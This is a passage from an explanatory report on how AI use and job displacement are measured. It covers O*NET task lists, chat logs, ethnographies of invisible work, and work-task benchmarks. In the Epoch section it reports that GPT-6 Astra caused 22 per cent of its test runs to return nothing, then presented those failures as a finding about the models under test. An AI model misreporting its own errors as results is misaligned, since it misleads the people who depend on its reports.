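| Editing written materials | ChatGPT | 15.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | Claude | 16.7% | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | Copilot | 23.2% | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The ten largest activities made up 46 to 61 per cent of AI use in the logs, compared with 22 per cent in the survey. The largest activity in the survey, directing an organisation's operations, accounted for 4.1 per cent of AI use there and almost none in the logs.

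Some difference is to be expected, because logs count conversations and the survey counts people. In Bick and colleagues' notation, an activity's share of all chats is

c = ω × a × n ÷ C

where ω is how common the activity is, a the share of workers who use AI for it, n the number of chats it takes each time and C the total number of chats. Suppose that editing a letter and fixing a program are equally common and that equally many people use AI for each. If the letter takes one chat and the program ten, programming gets 91 per cent of the chats.

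Bick and colleagues attribute more of the disagreement to how chats are matched to O*NET activities. O*NET tends to describe work by its purpose, so one of an economics professor's listed activities is researching topics in the field. If the professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data, a classifier that doesn't know the user's occupation will probably file the conversation under data analysis, which O*NET lists for other occupations. Chats from many kinds of jobs therefore end up under a few general headings. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational figures built from such matches, including those that Massenkoff and McCrory rely on, are likely to be inaccurate.

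The survey has the opposite fault. It could record AI use for editing only among workers whose top ten activities included editing, so its figure of 0.1 per cent is almost useless for estimating how many people use AI to edit. Bick and colleagues reasonably point out that O*NET treats most editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or a legal document. That works for a lawyer editing a contract, but less well for a shop supervisor softening the tone of a message to an irritable colleague, which belongs to no listed task. Both appear as editing in the logs, in unknown proportions.

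### Coordination, messages and odd jobs

Studies that used their own categories provide the clearest records of AI doing work that task lists omit. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) sorted messages from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, into a separate set of work tasks. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and large shares used it for messages and planning. Many less common activities did not fit neatly into the largest categories. Handa and colleagues also found many business emails among the conversations in which people delegated a piece of writing to the AI with little discussion.

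The survey has some evidence on coordination, because O*NET lists it for certain occupations. Among workers who resolve personnel or operational problems, 40 per cent used AI to help, against a predicted 17 per cent. The rate was 45 per cent for obtaining formal documents or authorisation, against a predicted 9, and 55 per cent for working out design details with other people. But it was only 7 per cent for notifying others of emergencies or problems, and nobody in the sample used AI to arrange deliveries.

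These figures are evidence against the interpretation that machines do only listed work. People use AI for articulation work in occupations where O*NET lists it, and they probably do the same where O*NET doesn't. The AI's contribution may be modest, though. Someone who uses it to resolve a personnel problem may only want a draft of the email that comes before a difficult meeting, and still have to hold the meeting.

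Following up with people is harder to find in the data. A reminder to a supplier about a late part would probably count as a message in the enterprise study and as some kind of correspondence in a log matched to O*NET. Neither label would show that the work consisted of noticing the delay and knowing whom to contact.

### One company's customers

A company's logs cover only the people who use its product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 per cent of American employment but 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations. A larger sample from the same company does not correct this imbalance, since it contains the same sort of people. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the data to match the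 workforce, the employment effects estimated from it shrank by 42 to 93 per cent.

Estimates of how deeply AI has entered each job also differ between logs. Handa and colleagues found that about 4 per cent of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to O*NET and put the figure at 0.4 per cent.

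### Use without replacement, and replacement without use

Even an accurate record of AI use would not show whether a machine had replaced anyone. Handa and colleagues relied only on the conversations when they classed 43 per cent of them as automation, in which the user hands over the task, and 57 per cent as assistance. A worker who gets a finished email from the AI has automated the writing, but may then rewrite half of it, and still has the job. The time saved might go into more calls, longer calls or a break.

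Replacement can also happen without any worker using AI. Customer service representatives rank second on observed exposure, and Massenkoff and McCrory say that the occupation's main tasks increasingly appear in the traffic from businesses' own software. But only 30 per cent of representatives in the survey reported using AI at work, about half the predicted rate. Both findings can be right if companies' systems answer some customers directly and the remaining agents take the other calls without AI. Agents may also overlook AI built into their call software, which Bick and colleagues warn the survey can miss.

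The survey's adoption rates cover only people who have jobs. If a firm replaced half of its agents with call-answering software, those who left would no longer count as agents, and those who stayed could still truthfully say they did not use AI.

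## Field studies of work that task lists miss

Studies based on chat logs and surveys sort work into categories that O\*NET's writers chose beforehand. Ethnographers instead spend weeks or months alongside the people they study, take notes on what those people do, ask them why, and sometimes film them so that they can comment on the recording. Their notes aren't limited to a list, so field studies are the best source on unlisted work. But these studies tend to cover a handful of people at one site, and ethnographers seldom measure how long tasks take.

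### Articulation work and invisible work

The sociologist Anselm Strauss developed the idea of articulation work largely in hospitals. Treating one patient takes a long series of tasks, which Strauss called an arc of work. Someone takes an X-ray, someone else reads it, a surgeon operates and a ward prepares a bed. Each of these tasks could go on a list. Articulation work is the work that coordinates them, such as noticing that the X-ray is late and persuading the operating theatre to swap two patients. It has no product of its own, and the only sign that it went well is that nothing went wrong. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Strauss's phrase for it, a "supratype of work".

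Sociologists usually credit the phrase "invisible work" to Arlene Kaplan Daniels, who argued in 1987 that people recognise something as work mainly when it is paid. They therefore overlook housework and volunteering altogether, and in paid jobs they overlook the tact and encouragement that look like part of a person's character.

Star and Strauss argued that people see all work through indicators and negotiate over which indicators count. A foreman can judge a bricklayer by the wall, but a manager looking across a room of people at screens has much less to go on, as Talking About Organizations points out. The manager has to rely on longer chains of inference from evidence such as log-in times or a monthly chart of cases closed.

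Their three patterns of invisibility are easiest to understand through the examples in *A Web on the Wind* (Nardi, 1998), the introduction to the journal issue that carried the article. People who employ a domestic cleaner see the clean house but treat the cleaner as though nobody were there. Everyone sees nurses, but their work fades into the background. The person and the work can also disappear together when a decision-maker sees only a set of numbers. Exposure scores have this effect, because someone who reads a score of 62 per cent for customer service agents sees neither the agents nor the calls they handle.

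If Star and Strauss are right, nobody can complete a task list by adding the invisible work, because which work is invisible depends on the observer. For automation, the observers who matter are the machine's designers and the managers who buy it.

### Two studies of telephone operators

In the early 1990s two research teams at American telephone companies studied operators and described them in opposite terms.

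In *Project Ernestine*, Gray, John and Atwood (1993) studied toll and assistance operators, who helped customers who dialled 0, for example to reverse the charges. New England Telephone was considering replacing the operators' workstations, and cutting one second from the average call would save its parent company about $3 million a year. The researchers used GOMS, a formal method that breaks a task into elementary actions and gives each one a duration. They wrote a script for each type of call, staged the calls with experienced operators, and picked one recording of each type. They then split each recorded call into steps as small as a decision lasting a twentieth of a second, many of them overlapping, and worked out which chain of steps determined the call's length.

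To predict how telephone operators would do on the new machine, Gray and colleagues put its keystrokes and response times into their model and kept the conversation the same. A rough calculation had suggested that calls would be almost 20 per cent shorter because the new machine needed fewer keystrokes, but the model predicted longer calls. A four-month trial with 72,450 real calls confirmed the model's prediction, and the extra time would have cost the company almost $2 million a year. They described the operators as recognising each type of call and following a practised routine, without solving problems.

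Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995), in *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, studied directory assistance operators at another company, U S West, who looked up telephone numbers in calls that averaged less than half a minute. Before counting anything, the team laid out typical calls on cards with staff from the company's training department. Some cards stood for what an operator was thinking or trying to achieve. The team then filmed ten operators, chosen by the union, for an hour each on live calls, asked each one to watch the film and explain it, and analysed 50 calls from each.

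Operators did at least one kind of what the team called knowledge work on 53 per cent of the calls, and more than one kind on 31 per cent. This included working out with customers what they needed. One caller asked for something like "vialsystics", and the operator asked whether that meant birth records, which an office of vital statistics keeps. Another operator asked whether a caller's offence was a moving violation, to find the right court. The company trained operators to ask for a place and a name. On more than half of the calls customers volunteered something else, such as a nearby street or a half-remembered name, and operators did knowledge work more often on those calls. At a second office 700 miles away, eight operators did knowledge work on 41 per cent of 410 calls. An observer scored those calls live, without film, so probably missed some of this work.

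The teams disagree partly because they studied different jobs. Toll operators did not handle directory calls. Muller and colleagues did watch one toll operator, for a single morning and 128 calls, and found knowledge work on 38 per cent of them. But 46 per cent of the calls were requests to put a call through, usually with some special way of paying, which is the work Gray and colleagues had modelled. Only 17 per cent of those calls took any knowledge work, so more than half of the remaining calls did. During one of them, the operator used a notice about a large forest fire in Montana to help a customer plan other ways of contacting somebody on the far side of the fire.

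The rest of the disagreement comes from method. Gray and colleagues knew that real calls varied a lot, mainly because customers talk differently, and they used a script to hold the conversation constant so that only the workstation would change. The script left out callers who don't know what to ask for. Scripted calls were the right way to choose a workstation, and Muller's method could never have found the lost seconds. But scripted calls are a poor way to find out what operators do, and Nardi quotes Muller's complaint that such techniques "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out."

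Participatory study has the opposite bias, because operators who explain a film of themselves are unlikely to play down their skill. The company and the union were also already working together to redescribe other jobs as knowledge work. A stricter definition would have produced a figure below 53 per cent. Still, the examples are hard to dismiss, and nobody could have found them with a script. In *Invisible Work of Telephone Operators*, Muller concludes, as Star and Strauss do, that whether work is visible depends on the observer.

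### What manuals and managers leave out

In *Talking About Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr described his fieldwork with technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. The company's manuals led from a symptom to a repair and worked well enough for ordinary faults. For strange faults, technicians relied on each other, swapping long stories about machines that had malfunctioned. These stories contained know-how that the manuals lacked, but a supervisor who saw two technicians talking over lunch would have thought they were just taking a break. Technicians also had to calm customers and teach them to describe faults usefully.

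People are more likely to misjudge work when they are further from it. AcaWiki's *Making Work Visible*, a summary of a 1995 article by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, gives the example of a law firm whose lawyers had a naive view of their paralegals' complicated interpretive work. Suchman compares descriptions of work to maps, which show some things and leave out others depending on the mapmaker's interests. This matters for the claim that displacement reaches only visible work, because a lawyer who thinks a task is simple is also likely to think that software can do it, and the firm may then buy the software whether or not it can do the task.

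Workers' own accounts of their jobs are not reliable either. Diana Forsythe, one of the contributors Nardi introduces, studied artificial intelligence researchers and found that they described their work as programming or system design, leaving out the meetings and other dealings with colleagues that the work depended on. The tasks that workers write in for O\*NET probably have the same gap.

Another contributor, Kristina Westerberg, studied managers of home care in Sweden, who solved awkward problems through an informal network of colleagues that cut across the official hierarchy. The computer system their employer planned to introduce served only the hierarchy. It took over form-filling and statistics, which the managers welcomed, but nobody discussed whether it could also help the network. In this case, machines reached only the official part of the job because the designers considered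 only that part. Computers could also have supported the managers' network, which relied on communication.

### The cost of being seen

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Iowa began publishing the Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard vocabulary meant to make nurses' work more visible. It has entries for humour and instilling hope as well as for wounds and drugs, so that hospital records can include them. Geoffrey Bowker, Stefan Timmermans and Susan Leigh Star studied the project, which created a dilemma for nurses. Vague entries keep the work out of the budget, but precise ones let administrators count each intervention, compare wards, and ask why a nurse is doing it instead of a cheaper assistant.

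Records that people keep to work together can become tools of supervision in much the same way. Suchman's example, according to AcaWiki, is the ground staff who track an airline's planes. They need the information to coordinate with one another, but managers also use it to evaluate them. Staff keep some slack between the schedule and the work needed to get a plane off the ground, and new tracking technology can change how much slack they have. Libby Bishop, also in the issue that Nardi introduced, defends this sort of slack. People use vagueness and small deceptions to spare feelings or fit in an urgent request, and software that makes everything explicit causes stress by preventing this.

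Qin and Cheon (2026) argue in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* that most workplace studies paid too little attention to why managers divide jobs into narrow steps. Researchers looked at how colleagues coordinate and largely ignored the relation between workers and their employers. Employers pay for hours but need effort, so managers have a standing reason to measure work, plan it themselves and leave workers with narrow steps. Jobs divided this way are also easier to split between a person and a machine.

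Qin and Cheon also describe a milder strategy, which Andrew Friedman called responsible autonomy, where managers leave workers some discretion because the firm benefits from it. Much unlisted work probably survives on these terms. The employer gets it without asking and has never had to decide what it is worth.

Writing down how work is done may also make it easier to replace with software. The sociologist Allison Pugh studied "connective labor", the work of making another person feel seen and understood. Pugh conducted about 100 interviews, mainly with therapists, doctors and teachers, and spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. In *The Irreducible Link*, a 2025 review of Pugh's book *The Last Human Job*, Thomé identifies two conditions for digital replacement, that the work is scripted and that it is counted. By these conditions, a clinic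 that gives its therapists a protocol and a daily quota has done much of the preparation for replacing them with software.

Automating a conversation depends less on having a script than it used to, since a model can learn from recorded conversations. Still, scripting makes replacement cheaper and changes what has to be replaced. A therapist who already reads from a protocol is easier to imitate than one who doesn't.

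### Unlisted work that AI creates

AI systems also create work that no task list mentions. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service that Hyundai operates. Software chooses each driver's passengers, pickup order and route. By design, it may lengthen one passenger's trip to benefit the others, and the driver is the only person in the vehicle whom that passenger can blame.

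The drivers told the researchers that they cope with this by trying to guess which decisions will annoy passengers. One starts watching the passenger in the mirror as soon as a detour comes up on the screen. They apologise for delays they did not cause, and they make up plausible explanations for the route because they can see little of how the software chose it. They also depart from its instructions by taking shortcuts or letting people off near the official stop, and one driver admitted to speeding to make up lost time. The logs may record the deviation but not the reason for it, so a driver who was helping passengers can appear disobedient. Sohn and colleagues want services to give drivers better explanations and more discretion, and they warn against turning this work into more metrics.

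The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers did not measure how often any of this happens. They also acknowledge that the software would run without it. Drivers soothe passengers because they share the vehicle and because passengers' ratings count towards drivers' evaluations. In a vehicle with no driver, a passenger might complain to an app, put up with the detour or stop using the service. The value of the soothing to Hyundai depends on which of these passengers would do, and interviews with drivers cannot establish that.

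Office workers who use chatbots face different chores. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) use the title phrase for the effort of making a general-purpose system usable for one particular job. They followed eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po in Paris, who were also working as interns, consultants or research assistants, for seven months from September 2024. The researchers collected more than 600 of the students' chatbot conversations, recorded 30 hours of group meetings, interviewed the students individually and gave them written exercises.

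The students had to split their work into pieces that the chatbot could handle. One law student had thought of an analysis as a single task but found that she or he had to give it to the chatbot step by step. The students also had to write instructions and read and check long answers, and several complained that the extra reading used up much of the time they saved on writing. One compared the chatbot to an intern who needs the same instructions repeated. Over the months, some came to feel like a conduit for text, copying and pasting where they used to write, and one said that tasks that had never been boring had become boring.

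When workers break a job into pieces for a chatbot, they are in effect writing a task list after the technology has arrived. In earlier automation, according to Alcaras and Ricci, employers and engineers divided the work first and then automated it. Their finding suggests that the border between listed and unlisted work can move as people use AI. For example, once a law student spells out every step of an analysis in a prompt, those steps exist in writing, even if O\*NET doesn't list them.

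The students also used chatbots for work that hardly any list would contain. One, who was nervous about phone calls in a second language, would ask for a short script before a call and then barely look at it. Two others asked the chatbot for reassurance they would have felt awkward seeking from a colleague. This is clear evidence against the idea that machines do only listed work, though the students would otherwise have done these chores themselves or gone without.

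The participants were eight students at an elite school, whom the researchers paid and repeatedly asked to reflect on what they were doing, so they are not typical workers. Alcaras and Ricci say, however, that later groups of artists and students gave similar accounts. Chatbots in 2024 and early 2025 also needed much more guidance than current ones, so some of this work has probably shrunk already.

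Lee and colleagues describe the work of getting AI accepted as well as getting it to function. One of them, a staff member at the University of Technology Sydney, kept field notes on a project there, a method called autoethnography. The project aimed to let colleagues without technical training ask Microsoft's Copilot questions about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log was likely to pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than Copilot could read at once, so the staff member wrote a program that joined and summarised the data first.

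Writing the summarising program was easier than getting it accepted. A manager publicly questioned the staff member's job title, a senior leader ruled that the project must cost nothing and go through central approval, and colleagues worried that it would make them redundant. At one point bureaucracy delayed the project for months until a senior academic stepped in. This is one person's account, and the managers might well tell it differently. The program can also run again without its writer, which leaves only the negotiating, and an organisation needs less of that once it has accepted a system.

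AI creates some work far from its users, who don't see the workers labelling images, rating answers and removing offensive material so that models can learn. Raval (2021) notes in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* that the term "invisible labor" has spread with the platform economy and now covers digital piecework as well as driving and food delivery. Pugh found related hidden work among coaches for counselling apps, who were supposed to follow a script but ended up adapting to each client. These jobs go to other people, so they don't help a receptionist whom an AI system has replaced.

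New unlisted work can save existing jobs only if it takes up a large share of the hours the machine frees. In the earlier example of ten workers, software that does 140 of their 400 weekly hours leaves enough work for six and a half people. If prompting, checking and explaining add 40 hours, the firm needs seven and a half. If they add 140, it needs all ten, but then the software saves no time and the firm has little reason to keep it. The figures are invented because none of the three teams measured hours.

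### From unlisted work to a protected job

People often cite field studies as evidence that machines cannot replace the workers in them. The studies show what kinds of unlisted work exist and what that work is for, but they rarely report how much time it takes. Muller and colleagues counted the calls that involved knowledge work but did not time that work. If the average call takes 25 seconds, and knowledge work takes 5 seconds on the 53 per cent of calls that involve it, it fills about a tenth of an operator's time. If it takes 15 seconds, it fills about a third. A machine that could handle only the other 47 per cent of calls would remove nearly half of the work if those calls last as long as the rest, even if it could do no knowledge work.

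The financial value of this work is harder to establish than its effect on hours. Muller and colleagues suspected that operators' skill affects what customers think of the service, but said they did not know. Nardi argues that companies that eliminate this work become vulnerable to competitors, and gives the example of small banks that advertise personal service. Competing this way may protect jobs at the small banks, but it did not stop the large ones from cutting service.

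Nardi's other evidence suggests that being invisible doesn't protect work. When organisations restructure, they often eliminate invisible work because nobody knows it is being done, so nobody allots time or staff to it. Apple closed its corporate library during a round of budget cuts. In a last attempt to save it, staff showed it to a senior executive, who remarked that the engineers should already know all this. Nardi thinks the library's work was valuable and that it closed partly because managers could not see that work. This is only one case, but it is plausible that invisibility makes work easier to cut, which is the opposite of the claim that unseen work keeps people employed.

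Pugh's argument leaves a similar gap. Pugh maintains that software cannot replace connective labour without harming the people who receive it. That may well be true, but a health service or a school can still save money by making the replacement. Pugh expects poor people to be the first to get an app while rich people still see human professionals. If that happens, connective labour will survive as an occupation, but many of the people who now do it will lose their jobs.

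Field studies are more useful for judging how hard a job is to split. Directory operators used what customers told them to decide what to search for, so a company that separated the listening from the searching would expect more mistakes and repeated questions. According to Nardi, one company did separate them, in a partly automated directory service designed around a standard, or "canonical", call, and the design was poor because real calls varied so much. Muller and colleagues then drew on what they had learned from operators to change what the machine said, when it said it, and what it left to the person. The new version did better with both customers and operators, and it cut the time operators spent on each inquiry. Telephone companies scheduled operators according to the expected number and length of calls, so shorter calls meant that they needed fewer operators for the same traffic.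 The occupation has since almost vanished in the United States.

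## Tests of AI on specified tasks and on whole projects

Field studies can show that people do unlisted work, but researchers have to test machines on that work to find out whether they can do it. If unlisted work is what stops AI, AI should do well with complete instructions and worse as the instructions leave out more. Tests since 2025 partly support this prediction, but the lowest scores come from projects with complete instructions.

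### Complete instructions

The best-known test of fully specified work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its O\*NET tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 test tasks. Each task had a request, any files the work needed, and the product a professional had made. The tasks would take a person about seven hours on average.

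For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared AI and human work without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at publication, at least as good as the human's on 47.6 per cent of the tasks. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the leading models have improved considerably since. Experts who compared the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so even clearly better work would lose some comparisons.

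GDPval consists almost entirely of work listed in O\*NET. The professionals matched their requests to O\*NET tasks, and the team left out anything that involved extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose test subjects by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because many tasks are not worth the price of a top model. That objection makes sense for tracking the best models. O\*NET is still a sensible starting point for studying displacement across occupations, though GDPval also misses the work that O\*NET's lists leave out.

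The GDPval team also ran a small experiment on missing instructions. They cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, removing directions such as where to find data in a file, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. This is the most direct evidence that unspecified work is harder for AI, since the underlying tasks stayed the same. But the researchers collected new work only from GPT-5, and a professional new to the firm might also have struggled with the short requests, though a newcomer could have asked questions.

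### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on entire freelance projects. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, including architectural plans, animated adverts, product designs and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the brief and input files for each project. Three evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at publication, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects.

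The design of the index does not support attributing the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 per cent to unlisted work. The freelancer who did each project also supplied the brief and files, which were meant to contain enough information to finish the job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. Lund and colleagues value the index because it records what AI does instead of what raters think it could do. That is an advantage over exposure scores, but the index still leaves out most of what they call the "connective tissue" between tasks.

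The agents mostly failed at work that a list of an occupation's tasks would include, such as making an animation. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI products, missing or malformed parts in 35.7 per cent, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 per cent. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, and some floor plans did not match the sketches. The agents did best on audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, so the kind of product probably mattered more than how much the brief left out.

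Scores have risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. These figures predate the November releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of the rise comes from better equipment. Each agent now has up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent inspects the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until this critic approves it or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50. The critic does a task that freelance briefs rarely mention, which is reviewing your own work critically before sending it.

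On the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, although with so few successes the pattern could easily change. If the agents failed because they struggled to fit many steps together, their success rate should fall with project length, as the AI's win rate did with task length on GDPval. The agents failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

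Checking the work proved harder to automate than ranking the models. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. Spotting this required opening the 3D model in the right program, a step few clients would think to list as a task.

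### Standards that the request leaves out

Employers judge work by many standards they never put in a request. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and marked them as it would an employee. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Even with many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

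Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected every one of these products or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would first suspect the set-up. This is a good example of unlisted work, and leaving it out spoiled the listed task.

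In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, which makes the comparison a little harsher than it looks. Staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do well, its scores will understate how much of the job AI has taken over.

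Software gives the clearest measure of unwritten standards, because many projects have both automated tests and a maintainer who decides which changes to accept, or "merge". SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems on which a change counts as correct if it passes the tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' changes that passed. The researchers do not consider this a fundamental limit on what AI can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

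In June 2026 the AI company Cognition launched FrontierCode, a benchmark built around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a real problem from an open-source project, and graders apply hidden tests and a marking scheme written by maintainers. The scheme covers whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. At launch Claude Opus 4.8 led the hardest subset with 13.4 per cent, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). The next day Anthropic released Fable 5, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports the company's figure for it on the Diamond subset, 29.3 per cent.

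Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. Two weeks later, when it announced Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1 per cent on the benchmark. Scores from different versions of FrontierCode are not directly comparable, but a model that satisfies maintainers about half the time is far ahead of the models available at the start of the summer.

Creating FrontierCode also meant listing work that had been unlisted. To grade the changes, maintainers had to write down what they look for, including conventions that contributors usually learn by having their work rejected. AI developers can then train models to meet those standards. Any good test of unlisted work has this side effect, since its designers have to describe the work before they can grade it.

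AI has also begun to do well in simulated offices where its duties change during the day. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), the ORGWorld test puts agents through nine-hour workdays in which they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20 per cent. Because the best model did so much better than most others, their weakness probably isn't a lasting feature of AI.

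| Test | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Full request and files | An expert rates the product at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% at publication, 70.9% in December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Client's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% at publication, 15.8% in July 2026 |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do | Share of the employee marking scheme met | 65% in October 2026 |
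| FrontierCode 2.0 | A problem in a software project | A maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% in November 2026 |
| ORGWorld | A simulated workday with changing duties | The agent completes the day within the rules | 69.6% in December 2026 |

The scores measure different things, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much missing instructions lower AI performance. Still, their order does not fit the claim about unlisted work. The lowest score comes from projects with sufficient briefs, and one of the highest comes from a workday with little direction. Leaving out instructions does lower AI's scores, as happened with the shortened GDPval requests, but so does work that involves 3D modelling or video.

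### What an assistant learned from the best agents

An AI system can also learn unwritten know-how from records of people at work. The main evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. Because the company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, the economists could compare those who already had it with similar agents who were still waiting for it.

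The assistant read each written chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on the company's past conversations, along with each one's outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The system found patterns in what the best agents wrote, so nobody had to explain what made them good.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for less skilled agents, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, so the assistant seems to have helped with the unlisted work of calming customers.

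Several results suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods. After it arrived, weaker agents' messages became more similar in wording to those of the strongest. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned something and were not merely copying its suggestions. A house style could partly explain the similar wording, but it would hardly explain the faster work during outages.

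The study also shows a limit to learning from records. Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which the typical agent had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the data for the system to learn from. Very rare problems leave too few examples, and much unlisted work involves problems of this kind, such as a fault that affects one customer in one month. The agents also worked in text chat, where the record of the conversation is nearly complete, and a person still sent every message. The study therefore shows that software can learn undocumented know-how well enough to coach somebody, but not that it can do the job alone.

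With a 15 per cent gain, 87 agents can resolve as many issues as 100 did before. The best agents, whose conversations trained the assistant, got little help from it and lost some of their advantage over new colleagues.

### Recording the rest of the job

Customer support was an easy place to start because companies already kept the chats. Employers and AI companies now want similar records of other office work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites press reports of growing efforts to collect data in workplaces, and a 2025 report that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their daily work on their own devices. It also describes simulated offices, where a model can practise an entire desk job on a virtual computer with an email inbox, Slack, coding tools and a web browser. There is much less evidence on how well models learn from screen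 recordings than on how well they learn from chats.

A screen recording captures listed tasks and also unlisted habits, such as always checking a second system before issuing a refund. If such recording becomes common, whether work leaves a usable record will matter more than whether it is on a list, and employers can record more of the job.

Recordings of work do not always show why workers act as they do. A system that learned only from the South Korean ride-pooling logs could treat drivers' shortcuts as random. Workers who know that their employer is recording them may also settle sensitive matters where they are not recorded, for much the same reasons that nurses worried about making their work too visible.

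Farboodi and colleagues built an economic model of this process, in which all work produces data as a by-product. The output of each task is

output = ψ_L × labour + ψ_K(data) × capital

where ψ_L is a worker's productivity and ψ_K is a machine's, which rises with the data relevant to that task. Each task goes to whichever is cheaper, as in the standard task model, but now doing a task gradually prepares it for automation. In their phrase, labour "trains its own replacement".

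How far automation goes depends on σ, how easily one task can substitute for another, and η, how strongly additional data improves the machines. If data about one task is of no use for others, the economy eventually automates everything when σ is at most 1/η. If η is 0.5, for example, this limit is 2. When σ is below 2, the economy still needs the tasks with little data, so it keeps performing them and data about them accumulates. When σ is above 2, investment goes to the tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the others.

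If data about one task also helps with similar tasks, and chains of such similarities connect all the tasks in the economy, full automation follows in the long run whatever the values of σ and η. A machine could then learn an unrecorded task from similar recorded ones. For example, a model trained on thousands of written apologies may well be able to make a spoken one.

Even then, the share of tasks that people do falls ever more slowly, and the last tasks take a long time to automate. People keep some tasks that machines could do because machines would cost more. The model gives only limited support to either side because it assumes that all work leaves useful data, and that assumption is in doubt for work such as a conversation in a corridor. It also leaves out unemployment, so it can describe wages and the division of tasks but not who would lose a job.

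### Access, colleagues and responsibility

Even a model with perfect scores would face obstacles that are absent from these tests. In GDPval the necessary files come with the request, whereas an employee has to know which files exist, get permission to open them and notice when one is out of date. GDPval also leaves out personal data and a company's own software. A firm can give an AI system access to its files, data and software, but it has to decide to do so and then connect them.

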